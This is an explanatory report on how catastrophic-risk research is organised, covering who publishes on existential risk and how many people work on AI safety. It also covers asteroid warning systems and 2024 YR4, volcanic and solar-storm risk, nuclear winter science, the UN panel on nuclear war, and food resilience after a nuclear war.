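Baum and Denkenberger have published the most documents. Many of the other prolific authors work on food, where a small group writes most of the papers. In the pandemics cluster, many people have written one or two papers each, so few of them could make the top ten.

The authors who publish the most are not necessarily the most influential. Jehn and colleagues call Bostrom, Ord and Ćirković the field's most influential researchers, based on the works that lead in citations and OpenAlex's relevance score: Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 collection and Ord's *The Precipice*. *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of these.

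About 75 per cent of the authors are men. This figure comes from software that estimates gender from first names, so it is useful only as an average, and it leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. The food cluster has the highest proportion of men, at about 85 per cent. Only the pandemics and biotechnology clusters are close to evenly balanced.

None of the ten most productive authors is a woman, though this is weaker evidence of a gender imbalance than it may seem. The chance that ten people picked at random would all be men is about 6 per cent (0.75<sup>10</sup>) in a group that is 75 per cent male, and about 20 per cent in one that is 85 per cent male. The average across all the authors is better evidence because it covers far more people.

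Jehn and colleagues suggest several causes, including biased professional networks, a lack of women in senior positions, and the field's origins in philosophy and in sciences that employ few women. The last explanation fits the differences between clusters, since the two most balanced clusters draw on medicine and biology, where women are much better represented than in computing or engineering.

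Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60 per cent of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute a substantial number, and very few authors work outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The search may exaggerate this pattern, because both phrases are in English. China, for example, has several organisations that work on AI safety, and some of their research may not use either phrase. But language can't explain why so few authors work in countries such as India and Nigeria, where scientists usually publish in English.

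A simpler explanation is that most of the jobs are in a few places. The best-known institutes are in Britain and the United States, and so are the main conferences, such as those at Stanford and Cambridge. Someone elsewhere who wants to enter the field may have to emigrate or work alone. Critics argue that the field's narrow membership also narrows its view of the risks.

The researchers don't share a journal either. *Futures* is among the most common outlets only for the foundational work, and *AI & Society* only for the clusters on AI and on reasoning. The survey itself came out in *Earth System Dynamics*, which mainly publishes research on the climate and the environment.

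As a result, papers on the same problem may go to editors and referees who have never heard of one another, and a newcomer has no obvious place to start reading. Jehn and colleagues propose a new journal that would be free for authors and readers, but they admit that the field may be too small for one. A journal that attracted a fifth of the 150 or so documents published each year would have about 30 articles a year. They also see an argument against having a journal, since generalists who publish in other fields' journals are more likely to meet the specialists they need.

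### Who is missing from the survey

The search relied on two phrases, so it missed some work that is very close to the generalists' own. For example, in 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used climate simulations to estimate how a nuclear war would affect the world's food supply, but their study does not appear in the results. The dataset also omits researchers at the University of Helsinki who study sudden losses of food production as large as some of those that worry ALLFED.

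The search can miss even a committed generalist. Jehn, who works at ALLFED, published a paper in 2024 on growing seaweed as food after a nuclear war, but the search missed it because it mentions neither global catastrophic risk nor existential risk. Researchers writing technical papers often see no need to restate why their subject matters.

The dataset contains a few papers on nuclear war, including one in which Pearce and Denkenberger argue that 100 nuclear weapons are enough to deter any attacker. These papers were too few and too scattered to form their own group. Research on asteroids and ecosystem collapse is also largely absent, although scientists have studied both for decades.

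These omissions make AI's share look larger than it is, because the missing work is in the older specialisms. But OpenAlex also does not cover internet forums and blogs, where much technical research on AI safety appears, and this makes AI's share look smaller. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jan Kirchner and others, who collected AI safety research from many sources and found only a small fraction of it in traditional academic outlets.

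Some irrelevant documents also remain, particularly in the cluster on transhumanism. The data end in July 2024, so they can't show whether researchers have since moved towards AI, as the field's funding has.

### Counting people

Counting researchers is harder than counting papers, and most attempts have focused on AI. These counts usually use *full-time equivalents*, so two people who each spend half their time on a subject count as one.

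In 2025, organisations concerned with AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff. Around 600 did technical research, such as testing AI models or studying how they work internally, and around 500 worked on policy, campaigning and related matters. The total comes from a list of just over 110 teams and organisations, with staff numbers estimated largely from their websites. A similar count for 2022 came to about 400, but some of the increase is due to the 2025 list being more complete.

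The count leaves out people in universities and companies who work on safety problems but don't belong to a safety organisation, and it can easily overlook groups in China. It also includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies many aspects of AI, though perhaps only a quarter of the institute's work concerns the most advanced systems. The count probably leaves out more people than it wrongly includes, so 1,100 is better read as a minimum.

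Broader definitions give much larger numbers than the count of staff at safety organisations. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" are working on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice and encourages people to take up this work, so it has a reason to stress the shortage.

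The highest figure comes from counting authors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines which researchers write papers together. It covers 4,564 people who had written more than one paper in the dataset. They were 22 per cent of all the authors, which implies a total of about 20,700, nearly four-fifths of whom had written only one. Many of these people work on the ethics of AI, which includes problems such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs, and would not think of their work as preventing a global catastrophe.

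Some of the best-known organisations are very small. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what new AI models can do, had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a *Business Insider* interview. Its founder, Beth Barnes, would like a team many times larger. She said METR could raise the money but could not find enough suitable people, even with salaries of up to $503,000.

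Far more people now work on AI safety than at the generalist institutes that helped to start the field. Together, GCRI, CSER, ALLFED and the newer organisations probably have no more than a few hundred people whose main job is to study catastrophic risks across several hazards.

The number of researchers working on disease depends almost entirely on who is counted. 80,000 Hours' *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy* puts the number of people working to reduce the danger of pandemics at "many thousands". Most of them concentrate on natural outbreaks, while 80,000 Hours thinks that human-made ones are much more likely to cause a global catastrophe. But it would be misleading to count only the specialists in engineered disease, because the two kinds of work overlap. A laboratory that can identify an unfamiliar virus quickly would be useful whether the virus came from a bat or a weapons programme.

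Similar problems affect any count of people who work on eruptions, asteroids or nuclear war. Twelve volcanologists who each spend one month a year on the largest eruptions, and the rest of the year on threats to nearby towns, would count as one full-time equivalent, although a government facing a giant eruption could ask all twelve for advice.

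## Why are asteroids better watched than giant volcanic eruptions?

Scientists watch asteroids more closely than volcanoes mainly because they can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead but can rarely predict a large eruption more than a few months in advance. Politics also played a part. The US Congress told NASA to look for dangerous asteroids, and NASA could search the whole sky without asking another country's permission. Most volcanologists work for national observatories, whose first duty is to the people who live nearby.

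### From the telescope to the United Nations

To find asteroids, survey telescopes photograph large areas of sky several times a night. Software picks out points of light that have moved between pictures, and the observatory sends their positions to the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house for such reports. By 2024 the center listed more than 34,600 near-Earth objects, according to *About the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (Koschny, Fast and Kofler, 2024).

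Three computer systems then estimate each object's chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory runs Sentry, the European Space Agency (ESA) runs Aegis, and an Italian company runs NEODyS. The systems use different methods, so a disagreement between them can expose a mistake or a doubtful observation. *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, Fenucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three teams work.

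If the chance of an impact is high enough, two international bodies get involved. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories, space agencies and individual astronomers, issues the warning. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of delegations from space-faring countries, considers what a spacecraft could do. It can recommend a mission to governments but cannot launch one. The UN General Assembly endorsed both bodies in 2013, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes IAWN's warnings to every member state.

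SMPAG's *Summary of the 8th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2017) gives the thresholds for each step:

| Step | Chance of impact | Width of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | no limit given |
| Countries start preparing on the ground | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years |

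Koschny and colleagues say that, under the first rule, IAWN warns of impacts within 20 years, while Farnocchia and colleagues say 50. The higher size threshold for missions reflects an assumption that preparing on the ground for a smaller object is more efficient than sending a spacecraft.

### The alarm over 2024 YR4

The ATLAS survey's telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. Astronomers could only narrow its width to between 40 and 90 metres, because a small, pale asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one. 2024 YR4 orbits the Sun every four years. All three systems found about a 1 in 2,000 chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

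On 8 January 2025 the Sentry system's estimate was five times as high as that of the Aegis system, mostly because the two teams weighted the observations differently. Sentry also allowed for one-second errors in the recorded times, which can matter when an asteroid is moving quickly across the sky.

On 22 January, with the estimates approaching 1 per cent, the teams met online. They asked astronomers about wind, blurred images and inaccurate clocks, and remeasured some of the pictures. They were trying to understand why their results differed rather than to force an agreement, but the results did converge. By 27 January all three systems calculated the chance of an impact at above 1 per cent, and two days later IAWN issued its first formal warning.

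SMPAG met on 31 January and again on 5 February. The asteroid might have been too small to meet SMPAG's 50-metre threshold, and the chance of impact was still below 2 per cent. SMPAG said publicly that it would follow the asteroid closely but that it was premature to recommend specific missions. The chance of impact stayed well below the 10 per cent that would have started preparations on the ground.

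### Why the probability rose before it fell

Sentry's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and dropped below 0.01 per cent five days later. To see how this can happen, imagine that astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a long strip of space, and that every point on the strip is equally likely. The Earth, which is 12,742 km wide, lies somewhere on it. As observations improve, the strip gets shorter:

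- strip of 1,000,000 km: 12,742 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.3 per cent
- strip of 400,000 km: 12,742 ÷ 400,000 = 3.2 per cent
- shorter strip that no longer includes the Earth: zero

Astronomers have gradually ruled out possible paths for the asteroid, while its actual path has stayed the same. Until the last step, every path they ruled out would have missed Earth.

In practice the points on the strip are not equally likely. The probabilities follow a bell curve, highest at the best estimate of the asteroid's path and lower further away. If *s* is the standard deviation of the curve, *m* the distance between its peak and the Earth, and *c* the width of the target, then:

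chance of impact ≈ *c* ÷ (2.5 × *s*) × e<sup>−*m*²/2*s*²</sup>

The first part of the formula grows as the uncertainty shrinks, while the second gets smaller the more standard deviations the Earth is from the peak. The published figures for 2024 YR4 imply a target about 16,300 km wide. This is wider than the Earth because the Earth's gravity pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss.

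- **18 February:** *s* was 153,000 km and *m* was 120,000 km, so the chance was 4.2 per cent × 0.74 = 3.1 per cent.
- **19 February:** *s* was 126,000 km and *m* was 200,000 km, so the chance was 5.2 per cent × 0.28 = 1.5 per cent.

More precise data raise the estimated chance of impact as long as the Earth is within one standard deviation of the asteroid's most likely path, and lower it once the Earth is outside that range. On 27 January the best estimate of the asteroid's path passed only about 500 km above the ground, but the uncertainty was so large that the chance of impact was just 1.2 per cent.

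Nobody could be sure that the chance of impact would fall. On 18 February the Sentry team picked ten possible orbits at random and simulated the observations that would follow from each. In seven cases the chance dropped well below 1 per cent by early April, and in an eighth it did so only after James Webb Space Telescope observations in May. In the other two it rose above 10 per cent.

### The Moon, and what the search missed

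After astronomers ruled out an impact on Earth, 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon, where the debris might have endangered astronauts and spacecraft. By February 2026 the asteroid was too faint for any telescope except Webb, which observed it on the 18th and 26th. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the new measurement was 14 times as precise as the earlier prediction of its position. NASA (2026) now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km above the lunar surface.

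*Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives the asteroid's width as about 61 metres and rules out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century. It was therefore big enough for SMPAG to plan a mission, though nobody knew that when SMPAG first met.

The system worked, but it found 2024 YR4 only after the asteroid had passed Earth. Radar observations in the first week after discovery could have ruled out an impact almost two months earlier. The Goldstone radar in California could have made them, but the asteroid did not yet look important enough. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA plans to launch no earlier than 2027, could have spotted the asteroid in October or November 2024 had it been operating.

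Astronomers have found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which could cause a global catastrophe. But according to Koschny and colleagues, they have found only about 1 per cent of those around 40 metres wide, which could devastate a city.

### Pushing an asteroid off course

On 26 September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one and threatened nobody. Before the crash, each orbit took about 11 hours and 55 minutes. The crash shortened the orbit by roughly 32 minutes, according to Greenwood (2026) in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. Much of the push came from rubble that flew backwards off the surface, as exhaust does from a rocket.

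ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in late 2026 to examine the damage. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) describes a stadium-sized crater that covers the full width of one side. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026) adds that Dimorphos is now tumbling, with boulders around it. These details matter because the force of the recoil depends on what an asteroid is made of.

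A small push is enough to deflect an asteroid if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second would move it more than 3,000 km from its original path in ten years, not counting the further drift caused by its altered orbit. But Dimorphos is only about 151 metres wide. A kilometre-wide asteroid of the same density would have about 290 times its mass, so the same crash would change its speed far less.

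Eight years' notice may also be too little. When 2024 YR4 still threatened the Moon, Barbee (2025) examined possible missions and judged deflection impractical. The best missions to inspect the asteroid would have had to launch in late 2028.

A nuclear explosion might be the best tool against some asteroids. In a 2023 exercise with an imaginary asteroid, SMPAG found that a nuclear device had the highest chance of success, though it wanted further study of other methods. Governments might well disagree about using one. *Responsibility to defend Earth as a core principle* argues that the current arrangements could not stop a powerful country from launching an unwanted mission on its own. A failed deflection might also move the point of impact from one country to another.

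### Who watches the volcanoes?

Volcano observatories look for signs that magma is rising. Seismometers record the small earthquakes it causes, satellites and ground stations measure the swelling of the land, and other instruments sample the gas it releases. In 1991 Philippine and American scientists used such signs to forecast the eruption of Pinatubo, and the authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people in time. The eruption cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius over the following year.

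But the scientists at Pinatubo had only about ten weeks between the first steam explosions and the main eruption. Instruments can show that magma is moving without showing how much will erupt or how much sulphur it will carry into the stratosphere. Many active volcanoes have few or no instruments, and some of the most dangerous have been quiet for centuries.

Other groups take over once an eruption has begun. Nine regional centres track the ash so that aircraft can avoid it, and satellites measure the sulphur. Scientists can therefore tell quite soon whether the eruption is likely to cool the climate, but by then nobody can prevent it.

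Even the record of past eruptions has large gaps. Ice from Greenland and Antarctica contains sulphur from a huge eruption in the 1250s, but scientists did not identify the volcano until 2013. It was Samalas, next to Mount Rinjani on the Indonesian island of Lombok. A Nautilus profile of the volcanologist Michael Cassidy links the eruption to a mass grave in London and attributes a cold period of several hundred years to it. The second claim is overstated, because the sulphur-bearing droplets from a single eruption fall out of the stratosphere within a few years.

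### The case for spending more on volcanoes

In *Huge volcanic eruptions*, a comment in *Nature*, Cassidy and Mani (2022) argue that governments have badly neglected this risk. Cassidy is a hazard specialist, and Lara Mani studies volcanic risk at a generalist institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Mani says that ice cores suggest a one-in-six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years.

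An eruption's magnitude depends on the mass of material it throws out, and each whole-number increase means ten times as much material. A magnitude 7 eruption throws out at least 100 billion tonnes. A one-in-six chance per century implies one such eruption roughly every 600 years, which fits the gap between Samalas in 1257 and the most recent one, Tambora, in 1815.

Cassidy and Mani compare these eruptions with the impact of an asteroid about a kilometre wide, which could also darken and cool the planet. Such asteroids hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. On these figures, the eruption is about 800 times as likely. The true ratio is probably higher, because none of the big asteroids astronomers have found is on course to hit the Earth this century.

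The United States spends more on planetary defence than on monitoring volcanoes. NASA's yearly budget for planetary defence is well over $100 million, and the DART mission alone cost more than $300 million. The US Geological Survey spends a few tens of millions a year on volcanoes, mostly to protect people and aircraft in and around the United States. Many other countries also pay for volcano observatories, but the world spends little on the few eruptions that could affect harvests everywhere.

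However, the one-in-six figure is the chance of an eruption, not of a global catastrophe. Tambora killed tens of thousands of people on nearby islands and ruined harvests in Europe and North America in 1816, but the total death toll was far below 10 million. A similar eruption today might do more or less harm. Magnitude 8 eruptions, which are ten times as large, happen only once in tens of thousands of years.

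Cassidy and Mani also point to the eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai in January 2022, which sent ash 58 km into the air. Eos' *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes* reports that scientists consider it a "near miss", because it lasted only 11 hours and led to four deaths. The eruption is a good argument for better preparation in the Pacific, where it caused tsunamis and cut off communications, but it is a weaker warning about the climate because it released relatively little sulphur.

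Even so, the case for spending more is strong, because instruments, satellite measurements and plans for sharing food would also help in smaller eruptions and cost far less than a failed harvest. Cassidy has since helped set up the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, a charity that promotes preparation for the most harmful eruptions.

### Could anyone stop an eruption?

Cassidy and Mani also want research into changing how volcanoes behave. They point out that geothermal drillers have already reached magma with little damage, and that there are plans to drill into a magma pocket at Krafla in Iceland. Ough discusses the idea with Anders Sandberg, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute. Another possibility is to leave the volcano alone and counteract the droplets that block the sunlight.

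The best-known proposal concerns Yellowstone, in the United States. In 2017 Brian Wilcox, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told the BBC about a scheme to pump water through the hot rock around the magma, cool it gradually and use the heat to make electricity. He thought this would take thousands of years.

A rough calculation shows why it would be so slow. Cooling and solidifying a kilogram of magma means removing about a million joules of heat, so the 100 billion tonnes in a magnitude 7 eruption would require removing 10<sup>20</sup> joules. A plant that drew off heat at one gigawatt would need about 3,000 years to do this, and more magma might well arrive in the meantime.

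Releasing the pressure might be quicker, but it could cause the eruption it was meant to prevent. Magma contains dissolved gas, which forms bubbles when the pressure drops, as in a fizzy drink when someone opens the bottle. Wilcox warned that drilling into the top of a magma chamber would be especially risky.

It would also be hard to tell whether the work had succeeded. Astronomers measured the new orbit of Dimorphos within weeks, but a volcano that stays quiet for fifty years might have stayed quiet without the drilling. If it erupted soon after the drilling, people living nearby would have good reason to blame the drillers. These objections apply less to small experiments, which could improve forecasts even if nobody ever controls an eruption.

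### Explaining the difference

Cassidy and Mani are wrong to suggest that deflecting asteroids also seemed inconceivable until NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In 1967 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a mission to deflect the asteroid Icarus with nuclear bombs, and NASA was already planning DART when the office opened. The systematic search for asteroids began more than twenty years before anyone moved one, so watching the hazard cannot have depended on having a proven way to stop it.

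A clear mandate seems to matter more. In 1998, under pressure from Congress, NASA set itself the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which it achieved about a decade later. A 2005 law extended the goal to asteroids at least 140 metres wide, with a deadline of 2020. By then NASA had found fewer than half of them, partly because Congress had not provided enough money.

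But in 2019 Congress also passed a law requiring the US Geological Survey to build a national early-warning system for volcanoes. That should help Americans who live near them, but the next eruption large enough to cool the climate may well be in Indonesia, where an American agency can install instruments only by invitation.

A space agency has an easier task. Its telescopes can search the sky above every country, and anyone can check its calculations against public data. In its review of the 2024 YR4 episode, NASA (2025) credits decades of improvement in technology and in the institutions that coordinate the work. NASA was judging its own success, but the three orbit teams' more than twenty years of experience support its view. The system still relies a good deal on goodwill. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) records that the organisers of a UN year of asteroid awareness in 2029 were still looking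 for someone to run its office half-time.

Predictability is probably the main reason asteroids are better watched, because it made the other advantages possible. Congress could ask NASA to find 90 per cent of the large asteroids and then check whether it had. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well, they can often rule out an impact for a century and turn to other asteroids. Volcanologists can't offer a legislature anything similar, because a volcano that looks safe this year needs watching again next year.

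### Solar storms

Solar storms also have official forecasters, but experts disagree about how much harm the worst ones would do. In a solar storm, the Sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, which usually takes one to three days to reach the Earth. The cloud disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives electric currents through long power lines. In March 1989, a storm blacked out the Canadian province of Quebec for about nine hours.

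John Kappenman, whom Ough interviewed, has argued that a much stronger storm could destroy hundreds of large transformers. These are slow to replace, so more than 100 million Americans might lose power, some for years. But in 2012 the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid concluded that the most likely result was a collapse in voltage, which would shut down the grid before the currents could ruin most of the transformers. Engineers might then restore power within hours or days.

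The two sides agree on most of the Sun's physics and disagree mainly about how vulnerable power grids are, which depends on the design and age of thousands of transformers. The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in about twenty years and did little damage to grids. However, it was considerably weaker than the storm of 1859, which struck before power grids existed.

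## How are researchers on nuclear war and engineered disease organised?

Researchers on nuclear war fall into three groups that mostly work apart: experts on weapons and treaties, scientists who model the climate after a war, and a few people who study how survivors would eat. Work on engineered disease is spread across several university centres, a growing number of small non-profits and a treaty with almost no staff. Neither field has anything like the asteroid network, in which a sighting passes through agreed steps from a telescope to the United Nations.

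### Three groups that study nuclear war

Arms-control and security experts are the oldest and largest group. They count warheads, study how a war might start and work out how one country could check that another was keeping to a treaty. Many have worked for governments or for the laboratories that design the weapons. Like the scientists of the Cold War, they concentrate on preventing a nuclear war rather than on the years after one. They have plenty to do at present because no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals since New START, which Gottemoeller negotiated, expired in February 2026.

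There are far fewer climate modellers. Most are atmospheric scientists at universities and civilian research centres, and some have worked on the subject since the 1980s. Brian Toon, one of the five authors of the 1983 paper on nuclear winter, was due to lecture on it at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) in October 2026. According to CISAC's announcement, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), scientists have written thousands of papers on the extinction of the dinosaurs but only tens on what a nuclear war might do to us.

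The food researchers arrived last. They include the staff of ALLFED and crop scientists at Pennsylvania State University.

Results mostly pass between these groups in one direction. Climate modellers give crop scientists figures for temperature, rainfall and sunlight. The crop scientists use these to estimate harvests, and ALLFED then works out how many people the remaining food could feed. Much less of this work reaches the people who plan for nuclear war. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article for *Arms Control Today*, Ross (2025) writes that the US Defense Department's assessments have covered only immediate military effects, such as blast and local fallout.

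Some security experts have begun to take an interest, though their work is still far from joint research. On 12 June 2026 Pugwash, its Finnish group and a disarmament project at SOAS University of London held a one-day workshop in Stockholm for natural scientists, political scientists, lawyers and policymakers. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers that build on the discussions. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, argues that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could raise food prices and cause water and power systems to fail far from any explosion.

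### From burning cities to lost harvests

Nuclear winter depends more on fire than on the explosions themselves. An explosion's heat sets buildings alight, and its blast starts more fires in the wreckage. If enough fuel burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, and the rising hot air can carry soot above the rain and into the stratosphere. The soot can stay there for years, partly because sunlight warms it and makes it rise further.

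The land below cools within weeks and rainfall drops, which ruins harvests far from the fighting. The soot also damages the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground as the sky clears. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, a study from Penn State, puts the worst ultraviolet damage to maize six to eight years after the war.

Many studies use the same two cases: 5 million tonnes of soot from a war between India and Pakistan, and 150 million tonnes from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. In the Penn State study, the smaller war cuts the world's maize production by 7 per cent and the larger one by 80 per cent, and recovery takes seven to twelve years. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) covers food from land and sea, and estimates that the larger war would starve about three-quarters of humanity if countries stopped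 trading food and did little to adapt.

Many of these studies rely on the same few climate simulations, so they are not fully independent. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), which estimates extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, uses simulations that other teams published in 2021 and 2025. If a simulation starts with too much soot, every study that uses it will exaggerate the harm.

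### How much soot would there be?

The main uncertainty in the physics is how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, sets out the reasons. The fires of the Second World War may be a poor guide, because modern cities contain different materials and have stricter fire rules. A blast can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that later starts a larger fire. Scientists have few measurements of the smoke from burning buildings, and their models of how rain washes it out are crude.

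The number of weapons matters too. The figure of 150 million tonnes assumes 4,400 explosions over cities, with no overlap between them, which works out at about 34,000 tonnes of soot per explosion. The largest of the four scenarios that the National Academies propose for future research has 2,000 warheads, and they want modellers to include a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. Suppose half of the 2,000 hit cities, and each of those produced as much soot as in the worst case:

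- all the soot reaches the stratosphere: 1,000 × 34,000 = 34 million tonnes
- a tenth of it does: 3.4 million tonnes

The first total is less than a quarter of the worst case, but Xia and colleagues estimate that a similar amount would leave more than a billion people without food. The second is below even the usual figure for a small war between India and Pakistan. Published estimates vary at least this widely, and some researchers doubt that a nuclear winter is possible.

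The best-known criticism came from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues there modelled the fires from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the climate much. Alan Robock, Toon and another climate modeller replied that the team had assumed too little fuel. Outsiders have struggled to settle the disagreement because the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available.

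Ross, a historian, traces the dispute to the institutions involved. In Ross's view, the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps open the option of striking first, and that strategy looks less credible if the attack would cause famine in the attacking country. Ross also complains that the laboratories' scientists do not collaborate with university researchers, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and publications.

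Readers can reasonably ask who gains from a finding, but the answer isn't evidence of how a city would burn. University researchers have commitments too, and many believe that their results weaken the case for a first strike. The weapons laboratories also don't all reach the same reassuring conclusion. In 2020 a team led by Benjamin Wagman at Lawrence Livermore, another of the laboratories, found that the climate effect depended heavily on how much burnable material the cities contained.

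Comparing models fairly would be more useful than arguing about motives. The National Academies recommend that separate teams test their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists have done for decades. They also want the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, to bring experts together to write the scenarios and to coordinate better mapping of what would burn in cities. This would require the two sides to cooperate, but CISAC says that no federal agency has developed a research programme.

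### The United Nations panel

The United Nations is conducting its first broad study of the effects of nuclear war since 1988. The General Assembly created the independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War on 24 December 2024, after Ireland and New Zealand introduced a resolution. Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, according to *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, an article by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. China voted in favour, and most of the other nuclear-armed states, including the United States, abstained.

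According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel must examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the local to the planetary scale and from the first days to the following decades. It must also identify gaps in the research. Its mandate includes radiation, whereas the National Academies' review left out fallout.

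The UN Secretary-General chose the panel's 21 members from governments' nominations and a public call. They serve as individuals, and their fields include nuclear physics, climate science, farming, medicine and economics. The chair is Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist and former deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki as a small child.

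Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reports that Tomonaga said the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". The remark was unfortunate, because he made it before the panel had done its work. It also goes further than the evidence, since a quarter of humanity survives even in the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled. Governments that opposed the panel could use the remark to dismiss its findings.

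Seven working groups are reviewing research, and the full panel meets every three months. On 30 April 2026 it consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York, during a conference on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026), participants wanted the panel to combine climate science, public health, economics and international security. The panel was still working in November 2026 and is due to give its report to the General Assembly in 2027.

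### Feeding people with little sunlight

ALLFED prepares for the possibility that prevention will fail. It studies any disaster that could remove at least 5 per cent of the world's food calories, or people's access to them, including large eruptions and extreme pandemics. The world stores only enough food for about six months, according to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), a review by four researchers, most of them at ALLFED. But soot from a nuclear war could block sunlight for many years.

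The review therefore counts a food as resilient only if producers could expand it before stored food runs out. ALLFED's main candidates are:

- crops that tolerate cold, which farmers would plant in warmer regions
- seaweed
- vegetables and other crops in simple greenhouses
- sugar from wood and crop waste, which converted paper mills could make
- protein from microbes that feed on methane, the main component of natural gas

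García Martínez and colleagues estimate that sugar made from wood could meet a person's energy needs for $0.43 to $0.91 a day, and that the same number of calories from methane-based protein would cost $1.65 to $2.81. People would need a mixture of foods because sugar alone can't sustain them, and some of the newer foods still need safety tests.

The cheapest measure in a famine would be for governments to give people much of the grain now fed to farm animals, which would require no new food. These animals eat 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops, and even chickens, which are among the most efficient, need about eight calories of feed to provide one calorie of food.

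Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, estimated how far such measures would go after a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. The table adds one measure at a time and gives the share of the world's minimum food needs that people could meet:

| Measures | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 15% | – |
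| Less waste, and less food for animals and biofuel | 29% | 52% |
| Stored food rationed over the coldest years | 37% | – |
| People's needs met before those of animals and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

The percentages are the shares of people who could be fed if each of them ate 2,100 calories a day and everyone else got nothing. In a world of 8 billion people, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion and 68 per cent is about 5.4 billion. With trade and every other measure, there would be nearly 2,300 calories a day for each person.

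Resilient foods add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it. Without trade, a country that grows more than it needs cannot help its neighbours, so the model does not count the surplus. Rivers and colleagues suggest that resilient foods could also encourage trade, since governments would be more willing to export food if they knew how to produce more.

The researchers describe this as a best case. The model leaves out broken power grids, shortages of fertiliser, continued fighting and the collapse of banks. It also assumes that people could build 190 million hectares of greenhouses, an area almost as large as Mexico, soon after a nuclear war. The estimate therefore shows that feeding everyone might be physically possible, but not that it is likely.

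The crop figures are uncertain too. For *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), ALLFED and Penn State scientists grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers with the light and temperatures of an extreme nuclear winter. All three crops did reasonably well in tropical conditions, where wheat produced about 60 per cent of the average global yield. In temperate conditions the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The team could still pick the grain by hand, but a harvesting machine would have missed much of it. Existing crop models do not include this problem, so they may be too optimistic about wheat. The experiment was small, with six pots of wheat in the tropical chamber, but it was the first of its kind.

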